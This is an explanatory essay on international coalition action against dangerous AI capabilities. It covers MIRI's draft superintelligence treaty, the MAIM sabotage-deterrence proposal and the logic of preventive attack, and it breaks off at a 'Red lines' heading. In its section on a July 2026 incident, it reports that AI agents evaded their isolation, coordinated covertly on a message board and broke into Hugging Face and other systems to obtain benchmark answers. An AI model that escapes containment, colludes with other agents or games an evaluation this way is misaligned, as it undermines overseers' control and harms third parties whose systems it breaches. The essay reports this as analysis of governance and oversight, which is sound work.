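# Coalition action to restrict dangerous AI capabilities, and the governance that must follow it

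## What coalition action against an AI capability means

Coalition action against an AI capability means coordinated measures by several states, from export bans to military force, against an AI capability they do not control. The capability is something an AI system can do, or may soon be able to do, that could cause mass harm or escape human control. Examples include giving practical help with a biological weapon and shutting down a country's hospital networks. Much of the debate concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built yet.

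The subject entered ordinary politics in 2025 and 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out a draft treaty to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI). MIRI is a research group which holds that nobody knows how to build ASI safely. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Two months later, VOA reports, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about dangerous AI incidents.

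No coalition has used force against an AI project, so evidence about the likely results comes mostly from attempts to stop nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and from what happened in countries after outsiders intervened.

### Where the boundaries lie

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defines a coalition loosely as separate parties with a common goal, then narrows the term to defensive military coalitions, which form to defeat an urgent external threat. Its examples are alliances between rivals: Athens and Sparta against Persia, the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. On this account, a coalition differs from NATO in that it exists to defeat a threat rather than deter one, and it lasts only as long as the threat does.

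The essay concedes that critics could deny that the threat is clear, external or defeatable. "External" looks like the weakest of the three claims. Persia lay outside Greece, but most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, the two states that MIRI wants to lead the coalition. If those two agree to stop their own companies, that is mutual restraint. Coalition action means acting against somebody who has not agreed, which raises most of the hard questions about force and legality.

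Domestic regulation differs from coalition action because the state already has authority over the company. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that US lawmakers unveiled legislation in September 2026 that would ban ASI permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. American officials would enforce this law on American firms. A British bill of the same month goes further. According to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, it would ban ASI at home and require the government to champion an international ban.

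The legal instrument a government uses does not by itself determine which kind of action it is taking. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, reports that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing two models from the AI company Anthropic, which then had to disable both. Export controls are normally aimed at other countries, but here a government was giving orders to a company in its own country.

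A company that pauses its own work does so without any outside authority, so it can also resume when it chooses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company delayed its frontier training runs after the July break-in.

Of the related kinds of action, unilateral sabotage is the easiest to confuse with coalition action because the physical act may be identical. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral "maiming" of an AI project, meaning sabotage, from multilateral maiming, such as a joint off-switch. A lone saboteur needs nobody's agreement and can deny involvement. Several states acting together have to agree on a mandate, meaning the legal authority for the action and its stated aim, limits and end. This makes them slower, but it also gives them some chance of agreeing beforehand on what they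 will do afterwards.

### Four kinds of target

What outsiders can do about the capability depends mostly on who holds it. If a rival state runs the project or shelters it as a national asset, outsiders can bargain with that state or threaten it, but it can also retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons.

Acting against a company is far easier when its government consents. Outsiders supply intelligence or technical help and the government enforces its own law, much as in police cooperation. But consent only helps if the government knows what its companies are doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents.

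If the government refuses, action against the company becomes action against the state. The government may refuse because it doubts the hazard or because it hopes for profit or power. MIRI expects some holdouts to find the prospect of wealth and power from ASI so attractive that no threat will deter them. Still, a government that is only protecting a company for its tax revenue has less at stake than one pursuing its own strategic programme, and outsiders may be able to compensate it for cooperating.

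A coalition may also face a system that no one controls any longer, with copies running on machines whose owners may not know it. Nobody can sign an agreement on the system's behalf or order it to stop, so there is no obvious party to deter. The coalition has to remove the copies from every country they have reached, and each of those governments has to cooperate or be overridden.

A case can change from one kind to another, perhaps within hours, and the victim may be unable to tell which kind it faces. Both happened on a small scale in July 2026.

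### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack software, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards for these tests. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI had meant to keep most of them isolated from the internet and from one another.

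OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service, then got onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for the solutions. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with help from a contractor at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, the investigators counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on the message board and about 700 of those that joined the attack.

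OpenAI says that most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but carried on because they had read that the grader would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

Hugging Face defended itself before OpenAI, the system's owner, contained the system. Hugging Face noticed the intruder, shut it out, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. The agents meanwhile kept working inside OpenAI's own network. An alert went off there on 19 July, and OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Only then did it deactivate and encrypt the research model and restrict access to it (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the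 company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, and by OpenAI's own account one of its teams had seen message-board activity in late May.

Two companies contained the hazard without a coalition. The episode is only limited evidence about coalition action, because the owner cooperated as soon as it understood what had happened, whereas states would step in when the owner was hostile or absent.

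Parts of the Hugging Face case also apply to governments. Hugging Face could clear its own machines but could not act against the source of the attack. It learned whose agents had attacked it from their owner, but a rival government might not admit ownership, or might not be believed if it did. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so the hazard has already crossed a national border. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

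### What outsiders can reach

An AI capability requires chips, data centres, electric power, weights, algorithms and skilled people. Weights are the numbers, hundreds of billions or more, that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.

The physical parts of an AI capability are the easiest for outsiders to reach. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition could find them, because few firms make them and large clusters draw conspicuous amounts of electricity. Purchase records, inspections and whistleblowers would supply the remaining information. Small clusters are harder to find. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which an ordinary business could easily afford, and they don't need a building that is conspicuous from the air.

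A coalition may be able to find the chips and still be unable to do anything about them. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States at roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 percent and the European Union at 5 percent. It gives no source, so the figures should be trusted only as orders of magnitude. If they are roughly right, all other countries together have about 5 percent. A coalition that included neither the United States nor China would be facing a nuclear-armed state in almost any case that mattered, and would depend on American computing while doing so.

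Weights are much harder to reach. An outsider might steal a copy, or destroy every copy it knows of, without being sure that none remains. Once a developer has published the weights, an outsider cannot eliminate them. Hugging Face, for example, first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the material. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own machines. No government could have recalled that copy. Any scheme for restricting capabilities also has to account for the harm of denying such models to defenders, who needed one here. OpenAI expects open-source models to match the abilities of its own agents soon, and quarantine by the owner will then not remove the capability.

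Algorithms and people are the hardest for a coalition to reach. Bombing a data centre does not erase the knowledge of how to train a model. Methods spread through papers and conversation, and as they improve, the same amount of computing yields a more capable model, so a limit on chips becomes less effective over time. States can prohibit certain research, interview researchers or refuse them visas.

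Outsiders have more leverage over a developer before a model is trained, when the developer still needs many chips. After training, having the weights may be enough to use the capability, since running a model takes far less hardware than training it. But the evidence that the capability will be dangerous is weakest before training, and a coalition will then find it hardest to persuade anyone, including its own members.

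### The ladder of means

The means available to a coalition run roughly from mild to severe:

- Diplomacy covers private warnings, joint declarations and hotlines. The US-Chinese incident channel belongs here, although observers were still asking before the November 2026 talks what would count as an "incident" and who would sit at each end.
- Sanctions make it more expensive to carry on. They can fall on a state, a company or named individuals, for instance through trade bans or visa bans.
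- Denial of supplies withholds chips, chipmaking equipment or rented computing. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China on 16 November 2026, including access to chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days. This was one state's policy; it becomes coalition action when other suppliers join in.
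- Seizure means taking possession of chips, machines or copies of weights. In a consenting country it needs a search warrant. Against a government that refuses, it needs soldiers.
- Cyber sabotage disrupts a project through its computers, covertly or openly.
- An air strike destroys a facility and whatever is in it.
- Occupation puts foreign troops in charge of the territory. No other means gives such lasting access to staff, records and hidden sites, and none leaves the interveners so plainly responsible for running the place.

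The order is only approximate. A covert cyber operation may be less provocative than a public embargo, and states can skip steps. Some steps may also become unavailable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state determined to stop one could threaten only missile strikes, which would risk nuclear escalation. More severe actions are also not always more useful. Sanctions have no effect on an AI system without an owner, and there is no reason to bomb a data centre if its government is willing to switch off the power.

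### The question and the four positions

Whether states should attempt any of this depends first on whether it can work. A narrow success, where an intervention achieves its immediate aim, such as destroying a facility, may leave the capability to return in a year. It also depends on who may authorise the action, especially when the target's government objects, and on which institutions and rules would keep the capability restricted, and keep order, once the action is over. MIRI cites the Bretton Woods conference, where the Allies designed the post-war financial system while they were still fighting, but few interventions have had comparable planning.

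Four positions compete.

- Scher and colleagues want a treaty, led by the United States and China, that halts the advance towards ASI everywhere and permits sanctions and finally disruption against those who defy it.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance and therefore hold back.
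- Supporters of denial would keep advanced chips and the equipment to make them out of a rival's hands, as US export controls on China already try to do.
- Supporters of agreement without force look to shared standards, outside verification and perhaps a new international institution, the programme that the European Union and 20 states endorsed in September 2026, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports, without the signature of either the United States or China.

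## A treaty coalition that halts development and enforces the halt

On 29 March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, with no exception for their own militaries, and to track every AI chip sold.

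Readers fought over Yudkowsky's passage about countries outside the agreement. If one of them was building a cluster, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*). He also wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if this made large training runs less likely. He later said he had meant conventional strikes, though he would carry them out even against a nuclear power. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* knew of no treaty that permitted force against a country that had neither signed it nor attacked first.

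By November 2025 Scher and colleagues had written a treaty that does permit this. Its fifteen articles keep the airstrike as a last resort and add inspections, deadlines and a governing council. A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

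### Why the halt has to be global

The case for a halt begins with the claim that nobody knows how to give an ASI the goals its makers intend. A model's behaviour comes from weights set during training, not from code that developers write line by line, and no one can adjust those weights by hand to install a particular goal. If that is still true when somebody builds an ASI, the system endangers everyone, regardless of who built it or why.

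A halt in one country would therefore delay development only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect most governments to comply out of fear for their own lives. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them. They think people who predict cheating imagine a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some state might take that bet, but think the real odds are far worse.

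This fits badly with another part of the case, Scher and colleagues' argument that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. They may be right, but 10 percent is much closer to the bet that Yudkowsky and Soares expect somebody to take than to certain death. A risk can be large enough to justify the treaty but too small to make everyone obey it, and the less risk governments see, the more the halt depends on force.

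MIRI's essay on coalitions describes a less united world than the one Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. One of the two leading powers is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Other states and big technology companies range from supportive to hostile. The hostile ones include holdouts that no threat will deter, so the coalition has to make it impossible for them to build ASI. MIRI adds in a footnote that fear that such actors exist may be enough to create the problem.

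Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a leader who dismissed the danger probably wouldn't take on an alliance of great powers that had promised to fight. Scher and colleagues likewise call deterrence core to their agreement. The position seems to need both deterrence, which would hold back most states, and coalition action to keep chips from the rest or destroy the chips they have.

Scher and colleagues also explain why they reject cheaper plans:

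- Waiting and pausing later could fail because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train.
- Better defences may arrive too late, and against some weapons, perhaps biological ones, they may never be good enough.
- A short pause in which AI systems solve the safety problem themselves would require early systems that are both capable enough and trustworthy enough, and they doubt that anyone could be confident of either.

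They admit that their plan has drawbacks. It gives up useful AI systems and the American lead in AI, it may leak secrets to foreign inspectors, and governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. They answer the last objection by arguing that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of an ASI. That is a reason to fear the present course more, but it doesn't reduce the risk that governments will abuse their new powers.

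How convincing these arguments are depends heavily on how large one thinks the risk is. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* wrote that Yudkowsky's proposals would be "deranged" if the risk were about 1 percent. Another replied that 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million.

### What the agreement forbids

The central limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors access to its data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely.

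These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that ceiling, and many of their developers had published the weights. Published weights can't be recalled, so the agreement bans large modifications to these models, capping further training at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing it takes, but nobody can tell beforehand what a new model will be able to do. They expect to revise the numbers as training methods improve.

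The rule on chips follows from the limits on training. A cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared site under inspection. Scher and colleagues assume, rather generously, that each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them then perform 1.6 × 10^16, and reach 10^22 in about 630,000 seconds, which is just over a week. Larger clusters are much quicker:

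| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Some existing models already exceed the ceiling and are still far from ASI. But a developer with a large data centre could exceed it in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to be on site before anyone decided to cheat.

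The last column doesn't match the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. Scher and colleagues' appendix puts off finding the smallest clusters until the second year. They think finding 10,000 chips in one place is probably easy, finding 1,000 is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A cluster of 16 chips needs two years to reach the ceiling, which limits the harm from the delay. The delay would matter more if somebody learned to train one model across many small clusters, and the treaty bans research into this outside monitored sites.

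Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras and measure electricity, and they might require slow connections between chips, which are enough to run a model but not to train one efficiently. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The coalition would supervise new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of those chips. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members. States could then own large AI clusters legitimately only as members, which gives reluctant states a reason to join. Smuggling has already weakened this kind of control. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably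 reached China illegally.

The agreement also restricts research, because a limit on chips alone would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Members would have to stop their researchers from publishing, funding or teaching prohibited work, and foreign officials could interview people who used to do such work. These rules are more practical than they sound because they would affect few people. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers and a new idea could still escape notice.

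The version on the book's website restricts research into every kind of AI other than machine learning. The November draft restricts only work that would materially advance progress towards ASI or make inspection harder, and it does not restrict specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

### Who decides

The two drafts differ most over who holds power. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* creates a new international agency with a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states that the other members elect. This council decides most matters by majority. In the November draft, the council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when they agree. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work.

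Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council, arguing that it reflects where power lies and is more flexible because fewer governments have to agree to a change. No agreement would work without these two countries, and neither is likely to let a majority of other states decide what happens in its laboratories.

But the consensus rule could prevent inspections of suspicious undeclared sites. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only after the council has approved the visit by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state must also accept the individual inspectors. In the book's version, a majority of the council could order the visit.

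The two powers keep other ways of checking on each other. Their inspectors work permanently at declared sites, their intelligence agencies continue spying, and the agreement promises asylum to whistleblowers. But each worries most about secret sites, where the suspected power has a veto.

### What Article XII permits

A member government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, the agreement's term for sabotage, seizure or force. Article XII sets the rules for Protective Actions, and its wording is almost the same in the November draft and in *Article XII*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

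**Grounds and evidence.** The article invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and extends it to pre-emptive action, a reading many lawyers would dispute. A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards ASI in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Neither draft defines "credible". Both drafts also lower the bar by presuming, in their definitions, that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at ASI. An attacker would therefore need evidence of an illegal training run, but not evidence that the run could produce anything superhuman.

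**Last resort.** Trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in emergencies and when time is short. But a large data centre can pass the ceiling in hours, so a government that wanted to skip these steps could usually claim that time was short. Scher and colleagues hope their five-day timetable is quick enough for states to wait for a ruling, but they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

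The permitted measures are cyber sabotage, intercepting or seizing chip clusters, military action against AI hardware, and physically disabling particular facilities. The force must be necessary and proportionate. The acting state must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the commander considerable discretion.

**Regime change and occupation.** A state may not use the threat of ASI as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, replacing a government or pursuing wider military aims. The article forbids annexation and permanent occupation, but it does not prohibit temporary occupation or specify who would govern the territory during it.

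When the action starts, or as soon as security allows, the acting state must publicly state its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it promises to stop. This statement is probably the most useful safeguard in the article, because other governments could hold the state to its announced aims. It is weaker for covert sabotage, where security might never allow a statement.

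The action ends when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when somebody verifies that the target has surrendered or lost its chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated. The third condition lets the acting state stop early, but none of the three sets a date by which it must stop.

Members agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as provocation or aggression. But non-members, which are the most likely targets, have made no such promise.

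The council reviews each action afterwards, and if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or poorly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. In the book's version, the council also reports to a conference of all members. The November draft drops the report and appears, from its voting rules, to require both the United States and China to agree before the council can condemn anything. Either country could then block an adverse finding against itself or an ally.

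Both drafts let a single member carry out a Protective Action without a vote. Under the November rules, a state that failed to get both council members to approve an inspection could therefore still bomb the site if it had credible evidence from its own spies. Because these rules require less agreement for force than for inspection, the coalition would not do much to check its strongest members.

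A state can't escape Article XII by leaving the treaty. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable, and it remains open to attack if it later works towards ASI. Scher and colleagues know that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters.

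Scher and colleagues observe that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They state it because a threat deters better when everyone understands it, and because written limits may prevent abuse. Their precedents include sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme, but they say that precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less careful, listing the American strike of June 2025 under the heading "This method has worked before".

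### The comparison with wartime coalitions

People often ask MIRI's staff why rivals would accept such a burdensome agreement and help enforce it. The essay argues that rivals have done so whenever the danger was great enough, and that ASI is at least as dangerous as the Nazis were. Besides the alliances against Persia, Hitler and Japan, it cites Britain and France, who fought side by side in the Crimean War 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars, and the United States and Iran, who both fought the Islamic State in Iraq.

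The examples show that states hostile to each other can still cooperate, but in each case the allies could see an enemy and agree on who it was. Persia was invading Greece. After German troops had crossed the Soviet border, Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, declared that the danger to the Soviet Union was also a danger to Britain. ASI doesn't exist yet, governments disagree about whether it would be an enemy, and many of them hope to own it.

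MIRI replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and it hopes this will happen soon enough to act. It also suggests that people can picture a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. This second reply doesn't help much, because the treaty is supposed to stop such a system before anyone trains it, so the halt would already have failed by the time the enemy was as visible as the Persian army.

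A smaller warning would be more useful, and the break-in at Hugging Face may have been one. The United States and China responded with a channel for reporting incidents. Scher and colleagues recommend setting up hotlines between the two governments now, but their six-stage plan puts the halt fourth, after years of disclosures and trial inspections.

The halt might also have to last for decades, whereas the longest alliance on MIRI's list, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years by the essay's dates, and several others lasted about two. The coalition's members would have no victory to look forward to, as wartime allies do, and would have to refrain year after year from something that the strongest of them could do at home. If a coalition lasts only as long as its threat, a successful halt might weaken this one by making the threat look smaller.

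Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In mid-2025, they write, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt development. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would find the will, and they may be right about leaders who came to share their estimate of the risk. But a president who put the risk at 1 percent, or who trusted his own country's laboratories to manage it, could understand their argument and still refuse to sign.

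## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Deterrence by sabotage would need less political will than MIRI's treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued for it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no great power will let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI if it can sabotage the rival's project first, and that the threat of sabotage will make each of them hold back.

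### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The leader might then build weapons or missile defences that make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. A failed recursion would also endanger rivals, because with so little human oversight the developer could lose control of the result. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

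According to Hendrycks and Khoja, states can already carry out the threat. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily bury them. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but only by spending time and money it needs to stay ahead.

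Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expect MAIM to become the default as governments notice the possibility. Sabotage without any rules could easily escalate, though, so they and Wang propose several ways to make it more predictable:

- States would tell each other in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. The responses form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. A government that suffers a mild attack then has a chance to back down before a severe one.
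- Developers would build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians.
- Governments would let rivals verify what their data centres are doing, eventually through inspections assisted by AI. Rivals could then distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.
- States would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that nobody could sabotage them.

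The last measure is the strangest, because each power would knowingly leave its most valuable technology exposed. In a reply to readers of Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of the paper suggests that states might even agree to keep their computing power in a few places after the technology no longer required it.

MAIM can begin without a treaty because each state can threaten the others with its own spies, hackers and missiles, without anyone's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja think only the more stable versions require agreed verification and enforcement. The main difference from a coalition is that the threat needs no joint mandate. The great powers are one another's targets, and each decides alone what counts as a provocation and when to stop.

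MIRI's Article XII at least requires a state that uses force to announce its aims and submit to a review. MAIM has no equivalent requirement and no plan for governing the capability after an attack. The sabotaged government stays in power and can start again.

*Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks and compares its authors to the Cold War analysts of Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the situation in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs a prediction about how states will behave with advice about how they should. The difference matters because rules for sabotage are plainly useful if it is coming anyway, but publicising the threat might create the danger if governments would otherwise have left each other's data centres alone.

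### Why a state might attack first

Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, calls this kind of action a preventive attack. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) defines it as using force, or related means such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before an expected or possible conflict. A pre-emptive attack aims to strike before the adversary does. Mueller says that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption, but a rival that is training a model isn't necessarily about to strike, so most maiming would be preventive in Mueller's sense.

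War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fail. One reason is that governments hide their real strength and resolve, so both sides may expect to do well in a war. Another is the commitment problem. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than its neighbour. It would like to promise fair treatment later in return for peace now, but once it is stronger, nothing will force it to keep the promise. The neighbour knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

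This can happen even if neither government is mistaken or malicious. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by Robert Powell showing that a shift in power can make bargaining collapse even when both sides have complete information. It adds that intentions can also change. A rival might believe one American president's assurances and still fear the next president, or fear what the same president would want once nobody could resist him.

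An attack is worth making only if it prevents more harm to the attacker, on average, than it causes the attacker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, and that an attack would do the state 30 units of harm and have a 50 percent chance of working. The attack would prevent 50 units of harm on average, so it is worth making. If the rival then spreads its project over many sites and cuts the attack's chance of working to 20 percent, the attack would prevent only 20 units and is no longer worth making. The rival can make the same calculation, so the threat loses credibility. With these figures, the threat is credible only while the attack has a better than 30 percent chance of working.

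Cheap sabotage is harder to discourage. A cyber operation that cost 5 would be worth trying even if it worked only one time in ten. Mueller makes the general point that defences discourage an attacker only if attacking is expensive, and some attacks on AI projects would need very little investment.

Sabotage can be worthwhile for the attacker without deterring the rival. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the rival and the project costs 20. If sabotage stops the project half the time, the rival still gains 30 on average by going ahead. The rival then builds and the attacker sabotages. To change the rival's decision, the attacker would have to stop the project more than 80 percent of the time or threaten something else that the rival values.

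The figure of 100 is also disputed, including by Fearon. In his own chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, he argues that advanced AI is unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence. To do so, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. For a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The defender could add decoys or hide weapons in the attacker's country. Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even though its economy is tiny beside America's.

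If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state has much less to lose from a rival's success, and an expensive attack would seldom be worthwhile. But Mueller argues that a leader who wrongly believed the country's deterrent was about to fail could still decide to attack. He also argues that China might not attack, because its leaders may be content to let American companies develop the technology first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would destroy what they hoped to steal.

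### Seeing the decisive moment

Sabotage has to come before the rival's lead is decisive, and outsiders may not see that moment approaching. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres, since progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than American frontier models.

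Arnold describes two ways this could go wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to act. Both governments would know how easily a breakthrough could escape notice. Each might fear being attacked by the other as soon as it seemed close to one, and that fear would give it a reason to attack first.

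More spying would reduce these errors but might also speed up the race, because a spy who can see how a rival trains its models can usually steal the method. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that security at the leading projects would have to fall within a narrow range, good enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but poor enough for rival governments to monitor the projects and interfere.

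Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, they argue, governments would be just as ignorant and frightened, and would have no inspections or agreed warnings to calm them. Hendrycks and Khoja also think there would be time to react, because most projections have superintelligence arriving months to years after a recursion starts.

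The first part of this reply is fair, since a race without MAIM would also involve sabotage. But under MAIM a government is supposed to act on what its spies report, so their mistakes do more damage. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of maiming gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and inspections are supposed to make detection possible.

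The break-in at Hugging Face gives a small indication of how hard detection would be. OpenAI missed early signs of what its own agents were doing, and a foreign intelligence service would have had far less information.

### Red lines

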